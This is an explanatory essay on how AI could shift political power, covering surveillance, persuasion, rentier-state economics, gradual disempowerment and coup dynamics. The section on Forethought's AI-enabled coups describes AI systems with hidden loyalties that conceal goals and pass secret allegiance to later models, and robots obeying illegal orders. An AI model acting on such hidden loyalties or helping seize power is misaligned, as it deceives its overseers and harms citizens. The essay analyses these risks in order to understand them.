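Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz classified 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010. They counted a regime as continuing while its leaders came from the same group under the same basic rules, so it could survive a change of leader. Frantz gives average lifespans from these data in *Authoritarianism* (2018). The hazards and half-lives below assume that a regime's risk of ending was constant over time.

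| Type of regime | Average lifespan | Hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 7 years | 14% | 5 years |
| Personal | 11 years | 9% | 8 years |
| Dominant party | 26 years | 4% | 18 years |

Parties may not account for all of this difference. The political scientist Benjamin Smith argued in *Life of the Party* (2005) that some ruling parties last because they faced strong opponents early and had to build deep organisations to survive. If so, a party that a dictator founds after an easy victory probably won't last 26 years.

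AI could upset the balance of power between a dictator and his allies. If he alone controls a system that reads their messages and tracks their movements, they may no longer be able to plan his removal, and he would have little reason to keep sharing power. If a committee controls the system, its members could use it to watch him. Surveillance could strengthen either personal rule or party rule. Personal regimes have been less durable than party regimes, but that record comes from dictators who couldn't watch everyone around them.

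### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known study of AI and political control, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), is about ordinary citizens. It tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress protest, and whether government demand helps AI companies innovate. The study used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

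Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images it analyzes. Police forces that bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of their new hires went into skilled desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it in places prone to protest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause unrest. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually brings more unrest had a smaller effect in areas where the police already had more AI. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests that the policing tools were responsible.

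The companies benefited too. Two years after its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

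One weakness is that the unrest records come from news reports. If officials who buy more AI also censor local news more heavily, some protests would go unrecorded, and AI would look more effective than it was. A fall in protest also doesn't mean people are more satisfied.

This kind of surveillance can make protesters easier to punish, but it doesn't always prevent protests. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later traced some of them, partly through phone data, but the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

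Language models extend surveillance from faces to what people write. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to Chinese authorities. This is evidence that people tried to use a language model for surveillance, but we don't know whether the tool worked.

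### Detecting dissent and organising it

AI makes it much cheaper to read what people write. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants for a population of 16 million. If a government could record 10,000 words a day from each of 16 million people, it would collect about 210 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. At 10 cents per million tokens, a realistic price for a small model, reading all of it would cost about $21,000 a day, or less than $8 million a year. Collecting the words would cost extra, but the government would no longer need large numbers of people to read them.

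Finding the right people is harder. Suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 protest organisers, and an AI system flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would get a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01%, the list would include about 1,000 other people. More capable AI could also investigate each person on the list, which until now has required human detectives. A regime willing to intimidate everyone on the list may not care about the errors.

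Repression also makes an AI system's training data less useful, because frightened people hide what they think. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In his experiments with Chinese censorship data, AI was less accurate at identifying posts to censor when there had been more prior censorship and repression. The problem was worse during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. Data from uncensored foreign websites helped correct this, so a censor can benefit from free speech in other countries.

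AI can also make organising easier by translating leaflets, planning routes and giving legal advice to people who can't afford a lawyer. The harder part of organising a protest is usually getting people to trust each other and believe that enough others will turn up, and AI weakens that trust if any new member of a group chat might be a police bot. Governments also seem to worry more about organisation than about complaints. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together in the streets, even when those posts supported the government.

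Where a government controls the phone networks, can make people use their real names online and faces no independent courts, AI probably helps it detect opponents more than it helps them organise. Where people have secure encrypted messaging and judges who limit searches, the government may never get the data it needs. Even under harsh surveillance, a protest can succeed if it grows faster than the police can make arrests. AI-run policing could therefore help a government by speeding up arrests as well as by detecting opponents. Whether it would also make rulers less dependent on police and soldiers is a separate question.

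### Changing what people believe

A government that can change people's minds has less dissent to detect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the models that did this best also made more false claims.

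These results may not carry over to a dictatorship. The participants had agreed to a conversation, but many people ignore political messages or distrust anything from the state. Opponents of a regime could also use persuasive AI. AI can persuade people with accurate information, too. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI about the evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

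The advantage shifts to the government if it decides which AI systems people can use. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused to answer about a third of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. Users can see when a model refuses, but it is harder for them to notice when an answer leaves out a massacre or a corruption case.

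Many people don't seek out censored information even when they can reach it. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free software for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time reading foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read uncensored news, many kept reading it and became more critical of the government. An AI assistant could have a similar effect if it brought up such information unprompted, or could help keep people uninterested if it never did.

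### Citizens watching governments

The same tools can expose officials. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie in 2016 to check the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress. It compared each claim with other public records and flagged thousands of suspicious ones, such as very expensive meals. A newspaper would have needed a large staff to check every claim by hand. More capable AI could do the same for more important records, such as contracts, court rulings and company ownership.

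Earlier technology gives some reason for optimism. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2021) uses surveys from 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As mobile internet reached new areas, people there became less likely to approve of their government and more likely to think it was corrupt, but only where the government did not censor the internet.

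AI gives citizens a similar advantage only if they can get both the records and an uncensored model to read them. Open-weight models help because a government can't easily remove a model people have already downloaded, but it can still stop publishing the records. Even with good records, Rosie could only flag a claim. Getting the money back still depended on politicians fearing bad publicity or officials being willing to pursue them.

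## Rulers' need for workers and taxpayers

A government that can identify all its opponents may still need them to go to work. Rulers depend on what other people produce, which they collect as taxes, rents or the profits of state companies. People can therefore sometimes win rights from a ruler who doesn't care about them by refusing to work or pay taxes, or by threatening to revolt.

### When a selfish ruler gives way

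Suppose people demand something that would cost a ruler C a year, such as better schools or a say in how he spends the budget. If he cares only about his own wealth and power, he will agree when

C < pW + qV

Here W is the yearly revenue he gets from people's work, and p is the share of it he expects to lose to strikes and unpaid taxes if he refuses. V is what staying in power is worth to him, and q is how much a refusal would raise the chance of a successful revolt.

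Suppose a ruler gets $90 billion a year from people's work and faces a demand that would cost him $10 billion. He expects that refusing would lose him 20% of that revenue and raise the chance of a revolt by one percentage point. If staying in power is worth $300 billion to him, refusing has an expected cost of $21 billion ($18 billion in lost revenue and $3 billion from the added risk of revolt), so he gives way. If oil wells or AI systems produce most of his revenue and people's work brings in only $10 billion, the expected cost of refusing falls to $5 billion, so he refuses.

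| Situation | Revenue at risk | Added chance of revolt | Expected cost of refusing | Response to a $10 billion demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People produce most of the revenue | $90 billion | 1% | $21 billion | Agrees |
| People produce little of it | $10 billion | 1% | $5 billion | Refuses |
| People produce little but are more likely to revolt | $10 billion | 3% | $11 billion | Agrees |
| People produce most of it, but AI could replace strikers | $4.5 billion | 1% | $3.9 billion | Refuses |

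People whose work is worth little can still win concessions if they are dangerous enough to the ruler, which depends largely on whether soldiers and officials would obey the ruler.

People could still have power over a ruler even if they produced only a small share of the economy. Suppose AI raised the ruler's total revenue to $1 trillion while people's work still brought in $90 billion. People would provide only 9% of his revenue, but losing a fifth of their contribution would cost him $18 billion. His loss becomes small only if he can replace them. In the last row of the table, AI systems could take over the strikers' jobs and keep 95% of the $90 billion coming in.

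The inequality doesn't explain why rulers grant votes when money would be cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested in 2000 that people don't believe a ruler who promises higher spending in a crisis, because he can cancel it once the protests end. Votes are harder to take back, and they give people some influence even when there is no crisis.

### Strikes, riots and the vote

Unrest came before several extensions of the vote. In 1830 and 1831, English farm workers smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing riots. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, and Parliament widened the franchise in 1832. In April 1893, Belgian workers began a general strike after parliament rejected votes for all men. Parliament reversed its decision within a week, and the electorate grew about tenfold, although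 richer and better-educated men received extra votes.

Belgian workers went on strike again in 1902 to demand equal votes. This time the government refused, its forces shot demonstrators, and the strikers went back to work without any concessions. Men got equal votes only after the First World War.

Some groups won the vote without being able to threaten those in power. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893 after years of petitions, when there was no realistic prospect of a revolt. Persuasion and competition between parties can therefore lead to reforms that the inequality would not predict.

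Rulers who need workers can also force them to stay. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Peasants in the west mostly gained higher wages and more freedom, but lords in much of eastern Europe later tied them to their estates. In Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work but can't vote. They risk deportation if they strike, so they can rarely withhold their work, even though it is worth a great deal to the state.

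### Oil and democracy

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when rulers need people less. A rentier state lives on income, such as oil revenue, that takes little work from its citizens to generate. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists two other conditions for such income: it comes from abroad, and the government receives most of it.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the state's earlier score. A state as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, scored about 1.5 points lower than a similar state without fuel exports. Exports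 of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments less revenue.

Ross considers three ways oil might hinder democracy. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support with public spending. They can pay for larger security forces. And a country can grow rich from oil without the schooling and specialised jobs that tend to create pressure for democracy. The tax explanation draws on the history of England and France, where kings who wanted more tax faced demands for representation. But Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

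Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil in the 2001 result was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This weakens the result because a country with a weak government might depend on oil, since few other industries survive there, and also stay undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) collected data going back to 1800 and controlled for each country's lasting characteristics. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited politically or seen no effect.

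In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo using the same data. Foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil-rich countries. Haber and Menaldo had also looked at resource-rich countries separately. Many of these became somewhat more democratic, but the rest of the world changed much more.

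Not everyone accepts this reply. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. There is fairly good evidence that oil revenue has helped existing dictatorships survive since about 1980, but much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

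Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect dictators once the state collected the profits. If they are right about the timing, the political effects of AI profits would also depend on who receives them. AI profits go first to companies, so a government would become a rentier only if it taxed or owned those companies. If the companies kept most of the money, people might have more to fear from the companies' influence over the state.

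### Why Norway was different

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that compares AI with oil, Drago and Laine (2025) quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why Norway is hard to copy. When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, reliable courts and a press that scrutinized the government. Politicians who stole the oil revenue would have faced prosecutors and voters, and the state saved much of it in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

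Norway is only a partial test of whether good institutions can protect people whose work the state doesn't need. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government has never been able to ignore a general strike.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 in resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each country's autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, where the sultan had fought a long rebellion in the south, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

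### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that powerful states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. If AI removes the first reason and weakens the second, the result is what they call the "intelligence curse."

In their account, employers first hire fewer junior staff because AI does that work more cheaply. Better systems then replace middle managers, and eventually some companies run without any human employees. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses business to competitors that replace theirs.

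With advanced AI, people who own capital would have much less need for other people's talent. An investor today has to find a gifted founder and persuade her to take the money, but he could instead fund hundreds of start-ups run by AI systems. People who start with nothing would lose their main way of becoming rich or influential, and those who already owned capital would keep a lasting advantage.

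Governments respond when their sources of revenue change. A state now recovers some of the cost of a school because educated workers pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, the state would earn more by spending on power stations and data centres than on schools, and rivals might overtake it if it spent heavily on its citizens. Citizens without wages would have little labour or tax to withhold in protest. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be worse than the resource curse in oil states, because oil can run out and those states still need people to run their offices and armies.

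They also say that if governments came to depend on revenue from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country.

A commenter on the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to do every job could also design weapons, so it is implausible that AI would take all the jobs in a stable world without becoming dangerous. This is a good objection to the later stages of the argument, which assume that the owners of AI can control it. It is weaker against the early stages, because companies could stop hiring graduates long before AI became that capable.

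### Losing influence without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of influence that could happen without anyone intending it. They argue that societies serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures have also depended on people to function, so those that harmed people too badly tended to fail. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second protection because we have never lived without it.

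Competition could remove two protections people have: institutions' need for them and their influence over institutions. A company that waits for a human to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People may also come to prefer AI companions that never lose patience. Each of these choices can make sense to the person who makes it, even though together they weaken both protections.

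Culture could also stop depending on people. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they could lose political influence, because the government would no longer depend on them for taxes and they would depend on it for their income. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while losing their say over what happens. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

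The two accounts differ over who benefits. In Drago and Laine's account, human rulers and owners follow their own interests and neglect everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, even the powerful could lose control. A president might sign laws that AI systems wrote, on the advice of other AI systems, without understanding what the laws would do. A generous elite could prevent most of the harm in the first account, but in the second it would be losing influence itself. Making each AI system follow its instructions wouldn't be enough to prevent that loss of control either, since every system could do its task correctly while society moved away from what people want.

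The argument about incentives is easier to test than the argument about drift, because researchers can compare oil states with others. No past society has run without human work, so the argument about drift rests mostly on reasoning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a financial crash or angry voters could interrupt it while people still had enough influence to change course.

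### What might preserve people's influence

Citizens don't have to be productive to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies typically spend more on pensions than on schools, partly because older people vote in large numbers. This is a good reason to expect established democracies to keep serving their citizens for some time. But workers expect to retire one day, so a government that cancelled pensions would anger them too. Votes also matter only if officials count them honestly and losers leave office. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while relying largely on oil revenue, before its leaders took control of the courts and the electoral authorities. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might change things so quickly that elections every few years would have little influence. And voting can't protect the billions of people who live without free elections.

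Another reply is that companies need customers. A shop does lose sales when its customers lose their jobs, and many companies would probably support government payments to households if sales collapsed. But no company can profit by giving money to its customers. If it hands out $100 and people spend all of it on the company's goods, it gets its $100 back and has given the goods away. Companies could also sell to each other, to governments and to the very rich. Drago and Laine give the example of an owner who wants to colonise Mars, a project that would keep mines, factories and power stations busy without ordinary consumers.

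Owners also need some public consent, since angry crowds can block roads and damage data centres. This need protects people only while the police can't easily stop such crowds, so it is another form of the threat of revolt.

Some work, such as nursing, teaching or live music, may stay valuable because people want a human to do it. If AI made most goods very cheap, people might spend much more of their income on these services. Simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh suggest that wages depend on how much work AI never takes over. If AI eventually does every task, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If some tasks always need people, wages can fall sharply and later recover.

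Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers after governments have lost the incentive to pay for schools. Scarce work may also give people income without much power. For example, a ruler could ignore a musicians' strike for years, but would notice a nurses' strike within hours.

People could also live on income from capital, but ownership would have to be spread much more widely. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold. If Norway's fund paid out 3% a year, each citizen would receive about $9,000, far below a normal wage. AI could raise returns, though the owners with the most capital might still pull further ahead. Small shareholders would also depend on the government to protect their property, and they would have no work to withhold if it didn't. Spreading ownership would therefore protect people's incomes better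 than their political influence.

### Jobs, wages and taxes in 2026

Either argument applies in full only if employers and governments can manage without most people's work. They were nowhere near that point in 2026. American unemployment was a little above 4% early in the year. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, though they found tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but other researchers have reported a similar pattern.

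Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. In 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, and later versions of their study found a larger gap. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Drago and Laine expected this pattern to appear first. However, higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic may explain part of the decline among young workers.

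Wages show even less sign of a collapse. In February 2026, Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported that pay in the industries most exposed to AI had grown slightly faster than average since late 2022. He found that experienced workers had done best, which suggests that AI was making their knowledge more valuable while doing some of the work beginners used to do.

Labour's share of income has fallen slowly. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% for the whole American economy and describe it as stable for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take about 120 more years to fall to 10%, though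 advanced AI could make it fall much faster.

Most tax revenue also still comes from people. The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about a tenth from taxes on company profits. By Drago and Laine's test, the United States is much closer to an ordinary OECD country than to Saudi Arabia.

But these figures may give little warning. Contracts, regulations and habit can keep people in their jobs for years after AI becomes able to do the work. Employment and tax receipts would look normal during that time, but workers would already have lost much of their bargaining power, because a strike would give employers a reason to replace them sooner.

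## Rulers' need for soldiers and officials

A ruler who no longer needed most people's work would still need people to carry out his orders. Soldiers have to guard buildings, police have to arrest opponents, and officials have to sign documents and release money. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs many of these people to cooperate at the same time, and they can refuse. Advanced AI could reduce the number of people whose refusal matters.

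### Why soldiers join coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes popular revolutions, foreign invasions and illegal extensions of power by sitting leaders.

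In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects the ideas that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which depends on public support. He spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, and analysed attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him as finding no evidence that popular opinion affects coups.

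Singh sees a coup as a coordination problem, in which each soldier wants to be on the same side as everyone else. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. If an officer would lose as much by joining a failed coup as by resisting a successful one, joining is safer whenever he thinks the coup has more than a 50% chance of success, even if he dislikes the plotters. If he would lose four times as much by joining a failed coup, he needs to be more than 80% confident that it will succeed.

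Coup plotters therefore try to convince the armed forces that almost everyone already supports them. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, plotters have often seized the main radio station for this reason.

On 1 September 1969, about 70 young Libyan officers and soldiers, many from the signal corps, overthrew King Idris while he was in Turkey for medical treatment. They took control of Benghazi within hours, and Muammar Gaddafi announced the end of the monarchy on the radio. Other army units quickly joined them, and a separate force assigned to protect the king didn't fight.

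The men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had far more formal power than their opponents. They included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. Television showed this and the trembling hands of the plotters' nominal leader at a press conference. Some troops went over to Yeltsin, special forces officers refused to storm his headquarters, and the coup collapsed after three days.

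The two cases differ in other ways too, since Libya's monarchy was weak, but they show that formal command of an army gives little power if soldiers expect each other to disobey. The crowds in Moscow may have mattered mainly because they made the coup look likely to fail.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the same data, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes. Over more than 12,000 country-years, that is about one attempt every 25 years in an average country. But eleven countries account for 31% of the attempts.

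These figures make coups look easier than they are. Powell and Thyne left out plots that never led to open action, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Many real plots probably end before any open action, when an officer refuses to take part or reports the plotters. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often refusals prevent coups.

Coups are rare in established democracies. Europe had 12 of the 457 attempts, of which four succeeded. According to PRI's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022), Singh names three conditions that make a country vulnerable: a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and a government that is neither highly democratic nor highly authoritarian. All nine attempts that PRI lists between February 2021 and February 2022 were in Africa or Myanmar.

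France came close to an exception in April 1961, when four retired generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President de Gaulle went on radio and television to order soldiers not to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt ended within days. When officers expect each other to obey the elected government, each has a strong reason to obey it too, but this protects a democracy only while its soldiers are people who share that expectation.

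### What a refusal is worth

If a plot needs fifty people and each independently complies with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only five people, the chance would be 0.9^5, or about 59%.

People watch each other, so real refusals are not independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that everyone believes the coup will succeed, in which case each person complies with probability 0.99. Otherwise everyone believes it will fail, and each person complies with probability 0.69. The average probability of compliance is still 0.9, but the chance that all fifty comply is now 42%.

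| How people or systems decide | Fifty needed | Five needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5% | 59% |
| According to whether they expect success | 42% | 71% |
| As identical copies of one AI model | 90% | 90% |

Needing many people therefore protects less than the simple calculation implies, and reducing the number from fifty to five makes less difference. Plotters also may not need everyone. If any 45 of the 50 would be enough, their chance of getting enough people is 62% even when people decide independently. But one person who refuses can also ruin the plot by warning the government.

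Identical copies of an AI model would usually make the same decision in the same situation, so a thousand of them would offer little more protection against an illegal order than one. But if developers had successfully trained the model to refuse such orders, the whole force would refuse, which no human army can guarantee. Whoever trains the model, rather than the soldiers, would decide whether to obey. How reliably AI systems follow such training is a separate question.

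A refusal can also matter when it doesn't stop the order. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. The public learned from the resignations that something was wrong, and Nixon resigned under growing pressure ten months later. If an AI system had simply carried out the order, the public would not have had that warning.

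### Three ways AI could make coups easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. All three require AI far more capable than existed when they wrote, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely.

The first is a workforce of AI systems that are loyal only to an institution's leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots that must obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. Clear rules would help, but they are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, for example, a court and a president may each claim to have the law on their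 side, and the AI system may not have enough information to judge who is right.

The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system could appear to serve the army or the civil service while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought describes this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover. It would also be very hard today to build a hidden loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing. That could change if AI systems took over AI research. An executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, including systems that the army later bought.

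The third is exclusive access to the strongest AI. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as an average American worker. If a company could run 10 million copies that each worked as well as a human expert, they would do the work of nearly 50 million people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. A few people with sole access to such a workforce could use it for political strategy, propaganda or cyberattacks, or to create hidden loyalties that outside inspectors, with weaker AI, would fail to find.

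A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to its own staff, a few customers and a group of companies that run important software, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This was probably safer than releasing it to everyone, but it left a private company to decide who could use an advanced cyber capability and who could prepare for it.

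### Presidents, generals and executives

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and each group starts with an advantage the others lack.

| | Head of government | Military leader | AI company executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Legal authority over the army and civil service | Command of troops and weapons | Control over how models are trained |
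| Lacks | Control over how models are trained | Legal authority to govern | Soldiers and public office |
| Main risk | AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law | Automated forces that answer to very few officers | Hidden loyalties in systems that governments buy |
| Who could object | Courts, legislators, officials and suppliers | Other commanders and the government | Employees, inspectors and the government |

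The head of government could probably most easily use AI to seize power. An elected president's demand for obedient AI would sound normal, since soldiers and officials are already supposed to follow lawful orders. A company executive would have to hide the plan from employees and customers, and would start with no armed force. A general has armed force but would need other commanders to stand aside, as in any other coup.

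The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War was an early example of the struggle over who sets limits on military use of AI. War on the Rocks reports that a Pentagon memo ordered the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. Whatever its purpose, this policy removes an outside party that could refuse some of those uses.

### Removing checks one at a time

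An elected leader can also gain lasting power by gradually weakening the courts, the electoral authorities and other bodies that limit him. Hugo Chávez tried both methods in Venezuela. He led a failed coup as an army officer in 1992, then won the presidential election in 1998. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, which let them fill the new seats with supporters.

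An important advantage of the gradual method is that people don't all have to cooperate at once. Suppose a leader needs the cooperation of ten officials, each of whom has a 50% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply on the same night is about 0.1%. If he can instead replace everyone who refuses and try again, the chance that he has willing people in all ten posts after five rounds of appointments is 73%. With loyal AI systems, he might not need the later rounds.

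Governments also have many powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, for example by checking every opponent's taxes and licences for violations. Chávez's supporters did something similar with a much simpler tool, a database of millions of voters that showed who had signed petitions to remove him. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found in 2011 that signers later earned about 5% less and were less likely to have a job.

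AI would probably make the gradual method easier first, because that method requires AI only for office work such as legal analysis, enforcement and campaigning. A sudden seizure would benefit most from robots that can replace soldiers, which are much further away. Training AI systems to obey the law also protects less against gradual change than against a sudden seizure, because the law may allow each step, as when a legislature enlarges a court without giving anyone an illegal order.

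Gradual change gives opponents more time to win an election, go to court or use AI themselves. A leader gains much less from AI if everyone has access to similar systems. He may also provoke a coup. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says some plotters told him they were responding to an elected leader who had become less democratic, but he later found that they had begun considering a coup years earlier. Army officers removed Chávez for two days in 2002, before loyal soldiers brought him back. Timoneda and his colleagues argue that failed coups give dictators an opportunity to concentrate power, and Chávez similarly used this one to purge the army.

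### How quickly armies could do without soldiers

Armies have often been slow to adopt new technology. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, cites early laser-guided bombs, which were effective in Vietnam before armed forces used them widely. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, expects AI to face similar delays. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, notes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

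Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and AI helps many of them find their targets, but each still needs at least one human pilot. Fully autonomous drones would be harder to jam, but smoke, bad weather and enemy decoys can confuse them, and small ones can't carry powerful computers. An American programme that promised several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 delivered only hundreds. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, believes the shift to wars too fast for humans to follow will take decades, according to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez.

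However, pressure to move faster is growing. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, and The Nation (2026) reports that seven of its projects aim to bring AI into use within months. He had already cut the staff of its main weapons-testing office roughly in half, according to War on the Rocks. Steckler thinks that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most barriers to military AI, but that some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve.

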